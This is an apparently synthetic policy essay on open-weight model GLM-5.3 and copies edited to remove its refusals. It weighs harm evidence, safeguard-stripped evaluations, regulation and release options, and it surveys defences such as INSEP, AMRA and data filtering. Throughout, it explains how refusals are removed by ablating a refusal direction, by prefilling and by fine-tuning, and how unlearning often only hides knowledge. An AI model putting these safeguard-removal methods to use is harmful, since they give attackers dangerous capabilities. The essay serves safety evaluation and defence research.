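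The case against a freely downloadable copy of GLM-5.3 with every refusal removed looks stronger than the case for it, though not by a large margin. The honest users who benefit have partial substitutes, and a narrower edit would meet most of their remaining needs. But removing these copies would do little to stop skilled attackers, who can prefill the original model's responses.

### Evidence of harm

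By early October, GLM-5.3 and its edited copies had been public for more than a month. On 6 October, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in a post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by then. Lambert also wrote that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that such a leak would have caused more incidents by accelerating existing risks, not by creating a new kind of risk.

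He was arguing against a prediction that others had made in public. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. GLM-5.3 is a fair test of that claim because it made similar ability available to everyone, and people removed its refusals almost at once. If a model with that ability and no refusals caused little harm, then removing the refusals could not have caused much either.

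A month is little time for criminals to adopt a new tool and carry out an attack, and for investigators to discover the attack and trace it to a particular model. Blanco points out that an attack can happen without anyone linking it to a model. Lambert also observed that public information mostly ties existing attacks to closed models, but this comparison is skewed because the providers of closed models watch for abuse and publish what they find, while a self-hosted model leaves no records with its developer. We would expect closed models to dominate the public record even if attackers used open ones just as often.

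In the second half of October, researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stood by his earlier post but said he was "nervous about it" and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software.

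Neither the discovery of that month's best-known flaw nor the scramble that followed depended on abliterated models. The flaw was in PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and it let an attacker take control of the computer behind an unpatched site. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that researchers found it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. They planned to distribute a fix before announcing the flaw, but the news got out more than six hours early.

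GLM-5.3 can find serious flaws. Lambert cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which used the model to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. He points out that a criminal would still have to put the site online, draw visitors to it and profit from the files. This helps explain how a dangerous capability can spread without a matching rise in damage, at least for a while.

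The clearest sign of a real change came on 24 November, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

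The rise began just after GLM-5.3's weights were released, which fits the idea that the model contributed, but the timing fits other explanations too. Several capable open models were available by then, and agents and automated tools were improving. Attackers who buy resold access usually get someone else's account on a hosted model, whose weights they cannot edit. Even those who did use open models may have left the weights unedited and prompted them with a cover story.

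Neither Lambert's observation nor the agency's report therefore isolates the effect of removing refusals. Lambert looked for harm from the model as a whole and found little in public. The agency found more attacks but did not separate edited models from unedited ones. To isolate the effect, an investigator would first need to know that an attacker had used an edited copy, from a seized computer or the records of a company that hosts one. It would be harder to show that the same attacker would have failed with the original. Judging by Anthropic's 92%, a skilled attacker would usually have succeeded with it.

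## Release decisions based on tests without refusals

A developer should judge an open-weight release by what the model can do without refusals, because anyone with the weights can remove them. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on its first edit of GLM-5.3 and reported the results a month after Z.ai released the weights. A developer can run the same test before release for about the same price. Tests with refusals in place are more informative for a hosted model, because every user has to get past the refusals.

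Few developers had published such tests by mid-2025, when *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed disclosures from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Meta said it had assessed chemical and biological risks but gave no methods or results. Alibaba reported how its Qwen models handled requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations. As far as the researchers could tell, none of the three had tested a model after removing its safeguards.

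### Measuring the safety gap

The toolkit is free software from FAR.AI, a research organisation. It removes a model's safeguards and measures what changes. It estimates "effective dangerous capability", which is how well a model gives accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. A direct test would need a set of dangerous questions with correct answers, which nobody could safely publish. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore estimate it by multiplying two numbers that they can measure separately.

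One number is accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless but cover knowledge an attacker would need. The software records the answer letter with the highest probability under the model, so it gets an answer even from a model that would refuse. The other is the harmful compliance rate on openly dangerous questions, 283 of them about biological weapons.

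Suppose a model with its safeguards intact has an accuracy of 0.70 and complies with 5% of harmful requests. Its score is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. After someone removes the safeguards, accuracy falls to 0.68 and compliance rises to 95%, so the score is 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646. The safety gap is the difference, 0.611. Nearly all of it comes from the rise in compliance, since accuracy fell by only 0.02.

The researchers found this pattern in Llama 3 models of five sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They removed safeguards by fine-tuning each model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and by abliterating every model except the largest. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions, while the modified ones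 complied with up to 95%.

The gap widened as the models got larger. If the smallest and largest models both complied 95% of the time, their scores would be about 0.52 and 0.81, purely because the larger one knows more. With safeguards intact, most scores stayed below 0.05 at every size, so a developer who tested only the original models would have concluded that the 405B model was about as safe as the 1B one. The Qwen 2.5 family showed the same trend, but two families are not enough to establish a general rule.

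Fine-tuning also made answers to harmless trivia questions worse, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, while abliteration left their quality about the same. A developer who tests only a fine-tuned copy could therefore underestimate how capable an attacker's abliterated copy would be.

The score is a rough proxy for danger. A model with no knowledge of the subject would still get a quarter of four-option questions right by chance, so at 95% compliance it would score about 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a model may also be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones on the same subject, in which case the score overstates the danger.

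For a release decision, the score after refusals are removed matters more than the gap between the scores before and after removal. A model with no safety training would have almost no gap, because it has no refusals to remove, but it would be just as dangerous as a safety-trained model with the same knowledge whose refusals had been removed. Llama 3.3 70B complied with many more dangerous requests than related models before any modification, which makes its gap smaller but doesn't make it safer. The gap is a good measure of how much a developer relies on refusals that an attacker can remove.

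### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Besides removing refusals, an attacker can train the model to be better at causing harm. OpenAI tested for this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

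They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles. They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and o3, a closed OpenAI model.

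The training made a large difference in biology. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the maliciously trained version scored above the baseline for human experts. Someone testing only the released model would have reported that zero as a safety result. Even so, the trained version beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point, and fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the trained version did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

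The cybersecurity training achieved little. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible on an attacker's own machine but would be hard to hide on a live system.

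OpenAI calls its threshold for these risks High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both fields. The case for release was that gpt-oss, at its worst, was generally no more capable than o3, and that other open-weight models could already do most of what gpt-oss could. The study contributed to the decision, but OpenAI also considered threat models and available safeguards.

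Testing gpt-oss after malicious training is much better than counting refusals, but the test has two weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, an error that favours caution. They also say they may not have reached gpt-oss's full capability, because their training sets were small and their tools simple, and this would understate the risk. Attackers can keep applying better tools to the same weights for years, so a test in 2025 can't set a permanent upper limit on the model's capability.

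The comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI's judgement of where High begins. The company was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the margin may not have been large. SecureBio's tests provide some outside evidence of gpt-oss's capabilities, but OpenAI decided how much capability was acceptable.

### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

The second half of OpenAI's argument rests on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what available models already allow. If criminals can already download a model that writes exploits, another model of equal skill helps them little. Withholding the second model would prevent little harm and deprive honest users of its benefits. This reasoning is sound for a single release, and especially strong when the existing model is open-weight, because nobody can withdraw it.

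A closed model is a weaker baseline because its provider can ban attackers or fix jailbreaks, and neither is possible with downloaded weights. Wallace and colleagues used one such baseline, a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the hosted model. Two models with equal test scores can also add different amounts of risk, since more attackers will use one that is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune.

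The argument becomes a problem when many developers use it in turn. Suppose the best open model scores 45 on some test of dangerous capability, and experts agree that 60 would be too dangerous to release. A developer publishes a model that scores 48 and says, correctly, that it adds only 3 points. A competitor then compares its model with that one and publishes at 51. After five such releases, the best open model scores 60, the level experts agreed was too dangerous, even though each developer passed the marginal test by adding only 3 points.

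Wallace and colleagues foresaw this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so that a series of small advances doesn't carry open models to a high or critical level. Freezing the baseline at 45 would not work either, because once a model that scores 57 is public, blocking one that scores 58 achieves almost nothing. A better rule is to fix in advance the score at which the marginal argument no longer justifies a release. Competing developers would all have to accept the same score for this to work, and a company acting alone can't make them.

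### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 53 exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption requires a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, so a restrictive custom licence may not qualify. The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

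Developers of those models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find (Article 55). This applies even if they publish the weights. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. Under the code, safeguards should be robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer plans to release the model. Ordinary refusal training could hardly meet that standard in an open-weight model. But each company defines the level of risk it considers acceptable, so the code does not set a score above which the weights must stay private.

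California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification, so it applies to open weights. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they deploy a new model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require them to remove the model's refusals before making those assessments.

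The two compute thresholds can give different answers for the same model. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the French company Mistral trained Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each chip managed about 10^15 useful operations a second, the total would be

4,000 × 10^15 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25

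On this rough estimate, Large 4 is over the European threshold but well short of the Californian one.

President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary federal accord in September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

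It is unclear whether the accord covers open weights. Most of its signatories, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, have released open-weight models, so an auditor could in principle ask how they decide whether to release them. Amazon, Mistral and Z.ai did not sign. An audit of a company's internal controls has no effect on a copy that someone else has already downloaded and edited.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a frontier AI safety policy, including Amazon, Meta and Nvidia but not Mistral or Z.ai. The policies commit developers to testing whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability. For an open-weight model, this commitment is much more meaningful if the company tests a copy that no longer refuses requests.

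### Mistral Large 4 and Amazon Ergo

Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October 2026. The safety figure in its announcement is an average refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious cyber requests, the highest Mistral measured among open models, compared with 87% for GLM-5.3. This figure is useful to a company that plans to deploy Large 4 as it is, but it is poor evidence about the risk of publishing the weights, because the model was tested with its refusals intact. Anthropic's edit removed nearly all of GLM-5.3's refusals, and there is no obvious reason why it would work less well on Large 4.

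The missing comparison matters because Large 4 has skills that are useful to attackers. It scored 51% on an independent index of finding, reproducing and patching software vulnerabilities, against 36% for GLM-5.3. Mistral presents these skills as defensive, and they are, but reproducing a vulnerability is also a large part of attacking it. There may well be a marginal-risk argument for release, since Mistral's own chart puts two other open models ahead of Large 4 on that index. Making that argument properly would require testing the models without their refusals, on attack as well as defence.

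Amazon released Ergo, which it says has 598 billion parameters, on 1 December. In its launch post, Amazon (2026) promotes the model's speed, cost and results on coding, science and office work benchmarks. Ergo beats GLM-5.3 on all seven coding benchmarks. An edited copy would probably get similar scores, since abliteration seems to do little damage to a model's abilities, but these benchmarks don't measure skill at building weapons or attacking networks.

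It is unclear whether Amazon tested Ergo with its refusals removed. Such a test could fit within Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which sets capability thresholds and calls for safeguards once a model crosses them. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) evaluated an earlier Amazon model under the framework in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. A similar report on a copy of Ergo with its refusals removed would give outsiders results to check.

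### Choosing how to release a model

A developer with a test result has more choices than publishing the weights or keeping them.

| Option | When the developer can still stop misuse | What honest users get |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Never, once the weights are public | Private use, customisation and research access at once |
| Delayed release | Until the weights are public | The same, weeks or months later |
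| Staged access | At each stage before the weights are public | Hosted use early, and the weights if the tests go well |
| Hosted access only | At any time | Use on the provider's terms |

Openness has large benefits, and a developer should weigh them as carefully as the risks. A hospital or a government can run an open model without sending its data to anyone. Amazon says customers want to use their own hardware and adapt models to their own data. According to Franzen, Mistral argues that security teams can't depend entirely on closed providers whose safety systems may refuse legitimate defensive work. Openness also helps safety research; for example, outsiders could not have done Arditi and colleagues' refusal experiment on a hosted model.

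If a model remains well below a dangerous level after malicious training, these benefits make full release the best choice, because delay would deprive users of them without protecting anyone.

Delaying release is more useful for a model with strong cyber skills, because defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws. Z.ai's two-week delay let selected partners start this work, although many organisations need longer than that to install a patch. The same delay would do much less to protect against biological weapons, because society can't fix its vulnerability to a pathogen in a few weeks. Developers should base the length of a delay on what defenders can do in that time.

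Staged access gives a developer the chance to stop before releasing a model's weights. Mistral offered Large 4 as a hosted preview on 6 October and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities. But it had already announced that it would publish the weights on 27 October. Testing is a safeguard only if a bad result can change the plan, and fixing the date in advance makes that harder.

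Mistral also kept training the model during those weeks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the extra training raised its coding and cyber defence scores, with Mistral measuring a rise from 28% to 41% on one coding benchmark. Early testers of the preview had therefore tested a weaker model than the one released. A developer who wants test results to apply to the released model should freeze the model before testing, or repeat the most important tests on the final weights.

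Hosted access is the right choice when a model exceeds the danger threshold with its refusals removed and the developer has no safeguard that still works after the weights are edited. Users lose the privacy and control that open weights give them. The provider's security also becomes the main protection, because anyone who steals the weights gets what a full release would have given everyone. A developer could avoid some of these drawbacks by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data, which would lower the model's score without refusals.

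## Defences against removing refusals from open weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights has one chance, before release, to try to make its refusals harder to remove, while an attacker can download the weights and try one edit after another. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, adds that the protection must be in the first version anyone can download, because an attacker who has the original weights can edit those instead. It is therefore too late to protect GLM-5.3 this way.

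The best of these defences now resists abliteration well in small models, but none of the defences gave much protection against retraining in the only comparison that included it.

### Protecting the refusal signal

Abliteration estimates the refusal direction from differences in activations and then removes it from the weights. A defence can interfere with either step.

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART ablate the refusal direction while training a model to refuse, so the model has to learn other ways to refuse. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that ReFAT reduced the success rate of an ablation attack on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%, and that DeepRefusal cut attack success by about 95%. However, harmful and harmless requests still produce clearly different activations, so an attacker can estimate a new direction from other prompts or at another layer, which the training may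 not have covered.

Extended-Refusal trains a model on longer refusals to spread the refusal signal over many tokens. An ordinary refusal is a short apology, so most of the decision happens in the first few words. Young reports that abliteration lowered the refusal rates of Extended-Refusal models by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models. The original evaluation tested only one kind of abliteration, so it is hard to say how well the method would resist more varied attacks. It also did not compare the method with other defences.

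AMRA and DDO plant false signals to mislead an attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. Suppose that direction is r = (0.6, 0.8) and a layer would normally write 5r, or (3, 4), to the residual stream. AMRA replaces r with a short random alias, such as (0.02, −0.01), so the layer writes (0.1, −0.05) instead. It also edits the later matrices that read the stream so that they respond to the alias roughly as they did to r. The model still refuses, but an attacker who averages its activations finds little trace of r.

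Truong tested AMRA on two models, using a score that is higher when a model is more likely to refuse. Abliteration lowered the score of an undefended Llama 3 8B from 10.0 to 5.7, and that of a protected copy from 10.2 to 7.8. On Gemma 2 9B, the undefended score fell from 7.1 to −16.0 and the protected one from 7.2 to −1.3, so the attack still partly worked. The protection did little damage to Llama, but it lowered Gemma's score on school mathematics from 56% to 34%, a loss few developers would accept.

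DDO adds a strong decoy, so that the attacker removes the decoy and leaves the real signal in place. Young reports that DDO reduced the success rate of an automated attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. A related method lets the attacker remove the refusals but makes most of the model's answers to hazardous requests false.

Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, are an older and broader defence. They redirect the internal representations that lead to a harmful answer so that the model can't continue properly. In principle this could protect a model that has already stopped refusing, but in Truong's tests circuit breakers made almost no difference to abliteration on either model.

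### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, take away the difference that the attacker measures. Their method, whose name is short for "inseparability", trains a model until harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. If p is the component of a request's activation along that direction, the separability of the two groups is

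d = (mean p for harmful − mean p for harmless)² / (variance of p for harmful + variance of p for harmless)

Suppose three harmful requests have components of 5, 6 and 7, and three harmless ones have 1, 2 and 3. The means are 6 and 2, and each group has a variance of 2/3, so d = (6 − 2)² / (2/3 + 2/3) = 12. If training then changes the harmful components to 2, 4 and 6 and the harmless ones to 1, 3 and 5, the means become 4 and 3, each variance rises to 8/3, and d falls to (4 − 3)² / (8/3 + 8/3), or about 0.19. An attacker who subtracts the means now gets a small difference that could easily be noise.

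The variances prevent the model from reducing d just by making all its activations smaller. Halving every number in the example divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction by four, so d stays the same.

At each training step, the software samples harmful and harmless requests, picks the half of each group that is easiest to tell apart from the other group, recalculates the direction and adjusts the weights to lower d. Destroying refusal altogether would be an easy way to lower d, so other parts of the training preserve the original model's refusals and its normal answers. Another part teaches the model to refuse even when its reply already begins with words of agreement.

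On Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama in the study, the distance between the group averages fell from 2.13 to 0.09 at the layer the researchers examined, while the spread within each group more than tripled. The model's protection seems to come from this overlap between the groups. When the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B without the separability term, its harm score under ordinary ablation was 0.38, compared with 0.05 with it.

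### Seven defences under five attacks

Earlier studies had each tested a defence against at most one form of abliteration, so their results were hard to compare. Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The six were ReFAT, ART, AMRA, circuit breakers, LAT (which trains a model while an adversary disturbs its activations) and Booster (a defence against harmful fine-tuning).

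Four of the attacks edit the weights: ordinary ablation, a variant that corrects for an offset, one that removes several directions, and an automated search over many edits. The fifth is prefilling, which here starts the model's reply with words of agreement. A classifier scored harm from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied with forbidden requests. All harm scores are for models under attack, so the baseline is an undefended model that faces the same attacks.

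| Defence | Harm, average attack | Harm, strongest attack | Overall score | Overall score, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.113 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.571 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.386 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.506 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.645 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.820 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.704 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
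| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.215 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

The overall score combines safety with usefulness, and higher is better. INSEP came first by a wide margin and lost little when the attacker could choose the best attack. It had the highest average score on every model, and another defence beat it against the strongest attack only on Mistral 7B. The strongest attack matters because a defence can stop one attack and remain vulnerable to another. For example, LAT almost completely stopped prefilling, with a harm score of 0.003, but the automated search raised that score to 0.506.

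The researchers designed both the best-performing defence and the comparison, so the size of its lead deserves some caution. ReFAT, ART and AMRA have no public code, so the team rebuilt them from their papers. On average, the rebuilt ReFAT did worse than no defence, which is hard to reconcile with its reported success on Llama 3 8B. The rebuilt version may be weaker than the original, or the original result may not carry over to other models and attacks. ART was also meant to be added to a defence against fine-tuning, but this study used it alone.

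Default settings also explain part of the gap. The researchers searched for better settings for five of the methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, with 100 attempts per method. The best overall score rose from 0.459 to 0.763 for circuit breakers and from 0.416 to 0.743 for AMRA, while INSEP's best was 0.949. But the tuned circuit-breaker model still had a harm score of 0.824 under ordinary ablation, the least demanding of the weight edits. Its average was good because it did well against the other four attacks, but an attacker would simply choose ordinary ablation.

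### When a low harm score means a broken model

A harm classifier gives a safe score to any reply that doesn't help with the request, including gibberish. A defence that damages the model can therefore appear to work. On six of the eight models, another defence had a lower harm score than INSEP, but it also made the model much less useful.

The overall score accounts for this by multiplying three numbers:

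(1 − harm) × lowest of (coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of general knowledge kept

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. General knowledge is the MMLU score, capped so that a defence gets no credit for raising it.

LAT on Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of only 0.003, but the model refused 86.8% of harmless requests and its MMLU score fell from 46.7% to 30.9%. Its overall score was 0.997 × 0.132 × 0.66, or about 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the undefended model. AMRA had a harm score of 0.007 on Gemma 2 2B, but only 17% of replies addressed the question.

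ART's failure on Llama 3.2 1B is harder to spot, because the replies are fluent. Asked for help with a provocative blog headline, the model replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant. The researchers found 163 such evasive replies in a sample of 500 harmful requests. To test whether the model would help if encouraged, they asked it to continue or repeated the request. None of the new replies was harmful, and 159 repeated the same non-answer word for word. The model had lost the ability to hold these conversations and was not refusing the requests.

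Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU can miss this kind of damage, as they can with steered models. When Brugere and colleagues removed the part of INSEP's training that preserves normal answers, coherence on Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 100% to 59%, while MMLU fell only from 78% to 68%. The damaged version had better harm scores, so relying on those alone would also have been misleading.

### The cost of INSEP on larger models

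INSEP's averages don't show the differences between the eight models. Each cell in this table gives the undefended model's result, then the protected one's. Harm is the average over the five attacks, and the other columns are percentages.

| Model | Harm | Coherence | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.60 → 0.09 | 99 → 100 | 6 → 9 | 47 → 49 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.46 → 0.06 | 100 → 99 | 4 → 11 | 40 → 41 |
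| Gemma 2 2B | 0.28 → 0.06 | 100 → 100 | 8 → 10 | 58 → 58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 → 0.29 | 100 → 100 | 6 → 6 | 64 → 61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.50 → 0.08 | 99 → 100 | 5 → 6 | 78 → 78 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.45 → 0.05 | 100 → 97 | 5 → 9 | 67 → 63 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.31 → 0.02 | 100 → 96 | 10 → 22 | 81 → 77 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 → 0.02 | 100 → 95 | 5 → 11 | 80 → 76 |

The protection worked best on the two 14B models, but the side effects were worst on the three largest models. Each lost almost four points on MMLU and two to four points of coherence, and their over-refusal roughly doubled. Better settings might reduce these side effects. Still, GLM-5.3 has more than twenty times as many parameters as the largest model tested, and nobody has shown how INSEP would affect a model of that size.

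INSEP protects the activations at the last token of the prompt, but a more determined attacker could also search earlier tokens. When the search included the four tokens before the last, the worst-case harm score on Llama 3.2 1B was 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced the score to 0.13 but took more than three times as many steps.

The attackers also estimated their directions from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training prompts, which gave the defence an advantage. INSEP also kept harm low in a separate check on Llama 3.2 1B with unrelated prompts, at 0.03 compared with 0.49 without the defence. The study did not test an attacker who searches step by step for a new direction on the protected model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on ordinary models. Brugere and colleagues accept that INSEP makes attacks more expensive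 but not impossible. That may deter hobbyists, but Anthropic's first edit of GLM-5.3 cost only about $4,400, so the cost would have to rise a great deal to stop an organised group.

### Newer models are not consistently harder to edit

Developers could in principle build such protection into their ordinary safety training, which would make refusals harder to remove with each generation of models. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer models, including Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, and Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.8. He edited each model with the same search budget, then measured how many of 972 harmful requests it still refused.

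With methods that remove a direction, the newer models kept between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than the older ones. With a newer kind of edit, fitted by optimisation without looking for a direction, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. Only the OLMo pair's increase under direction-based editing was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. Gemma's apparent improvement came from requests for malicious code and reversed on the public test sets.

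Even a real increase might not come from better safety training. Some newer models process each layer's output in a way that lets part of an ablated direction back into the residual stream, so the edit is incomplete for reasons unrelated to refusal. Young ran the optimised edit only once on each of the larger models, so those results are preliminary, but they are enough to show that a developer can't assume its latest model is more robust than its last one.

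### Retraining defeats the same defences

An attacker who can't find the refusal direction can fine-tune the model on harmful examples instead. Brugere and colleagues excluded this attack from their main comparison but tested it on Llama 3.2 1B. After 100 training steps, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.727 and the INSEP model 0.717. The other defences, including Booster, which is designed to resist fine-tuning, scored between 0.705 and 0.790. Four of the seven defences had worse harm scores than the undefended model.

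This result covers only one small model and one kind of fine-tuning, but it is bad for all seven defences. They make abliteration harder but leave models open to fine-tuning, which was already cheap in 2024. INSEP therefore helps mostly against people who want a quick edit with no training. That is still useful, since Nanda found that many people used abliteration because it was easier than fine-tuning.

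Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) trains a model to resist malicious fine-tuning by simulating it. Each round of training fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, checks whether the safeguard has survived, and adjusts the original weights so that the safeguard survives better next time. After many rounds, ordinary fine-tuning should have trouble restoring the harmful behaviour.

The weakness is that the developer has to choose which attacks to simulate. Young cites tests on Llama 3.1 8B in which abliteration succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against defences designed to resist fine-tuning, compared with 99% without a defence. He also cites evidence that small changes to an attack can defeat a defence that was claimed to be durable. A developer would therefore need protection against both abliteration and fine-tuning, and no combination of defences has yet passed a broad test of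 both.

### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Removing a model's refusals matters less if the model doesn't know anything dangerous. Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge after training, by changing the weights until the model fails questions on a hazardous subject. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, examined public models that had been through unlearning on cybersecurity and concluded in November 2026 that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

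新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) reports that some of the unlearned models did little better than guessing on four-option questions. The researchers then ignored the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

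The knowledge seemed to be hidden in two ways. Some methods act like a backdoor triggered by text about cybersecurity, which scrambles the model's internal computation. Others, including TAR, let the answer form in the middle layers and suppress it near the output. In a few models, restoring several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some correct answers rank first again.

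One of the experiments closely resembles refusal removal. Two of the unlearning methods shifted the model's activations for cybersecurity questions in one consistent direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Unlearning here has the same weakness as refusal training, because both depend heavily on a single direction.

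Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate how much knowledge an attacker recovers, because a model may rank the correct option first out of four without being able to give a usable explanation. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* found that fine-tuning on school mathematics, an unrelated subject, raised hazardous-knowledge scores for five of six unlearning methods, though for one of the five the rise may have been only a general improvement. When the researchers read the recovered answers, 40% to 47% seemed genuine, and the rest contradicted themselves or became incoherent.

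Other evidence still suggests that unlearning hides knowledge instead of removing it. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that a model can pass the standard tests of forgetting and then fail when researchers change the questions or use strategic prompts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites a series of studies in which a few steps of hostile fine-tuning defeated current unlearning methods. Unlearning is therefore not a good reason to release a dangerous model's weights.

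The alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data, and the resulting models withstood fine-tuning on such text far better than models protected after training. An attacker who removes the refusals from such a model gets one that complies with requests about biological threats but lacks the knowledge to answer them.

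Filtering has to happen before pretraining, the most expensive stage, so a developer can't try several versions cheaply. Anthropic has tested a method called GRAM that avoids this problem. During training, what the model learns about each dual-use subject goes into a separate module, which the developer can later delete. The researchers trained a model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Deleting a module removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as never training on it, without reducing general performance. Deletion was also about as resistant as filtering to an attacker's attempt to restore the knowledge with a small amount of malicious data.

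A developer could use this to offer vetted users the full model on its own servers and publish weights that leave out the most dangerous modules. The approach looks most promising for biology, where the hazardous knowledge is fairly specialised. Skill at attacking software overlaps much more with ordinary programming, which open-model users want. A model good at finding bugs may also reconstruct much of what the deleted module contained. Neither method can stop an attacker from supplying the missing facts in a prompt or through a web search.

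Filtering and removable modules appear to resist retraining best, though they don't keep a model refusing. INSEP performed best against abliteration, but in its developers' own tests and on small models. Combining INSEP with filtering or removable modules would be reasonable, since they protect against different failures.

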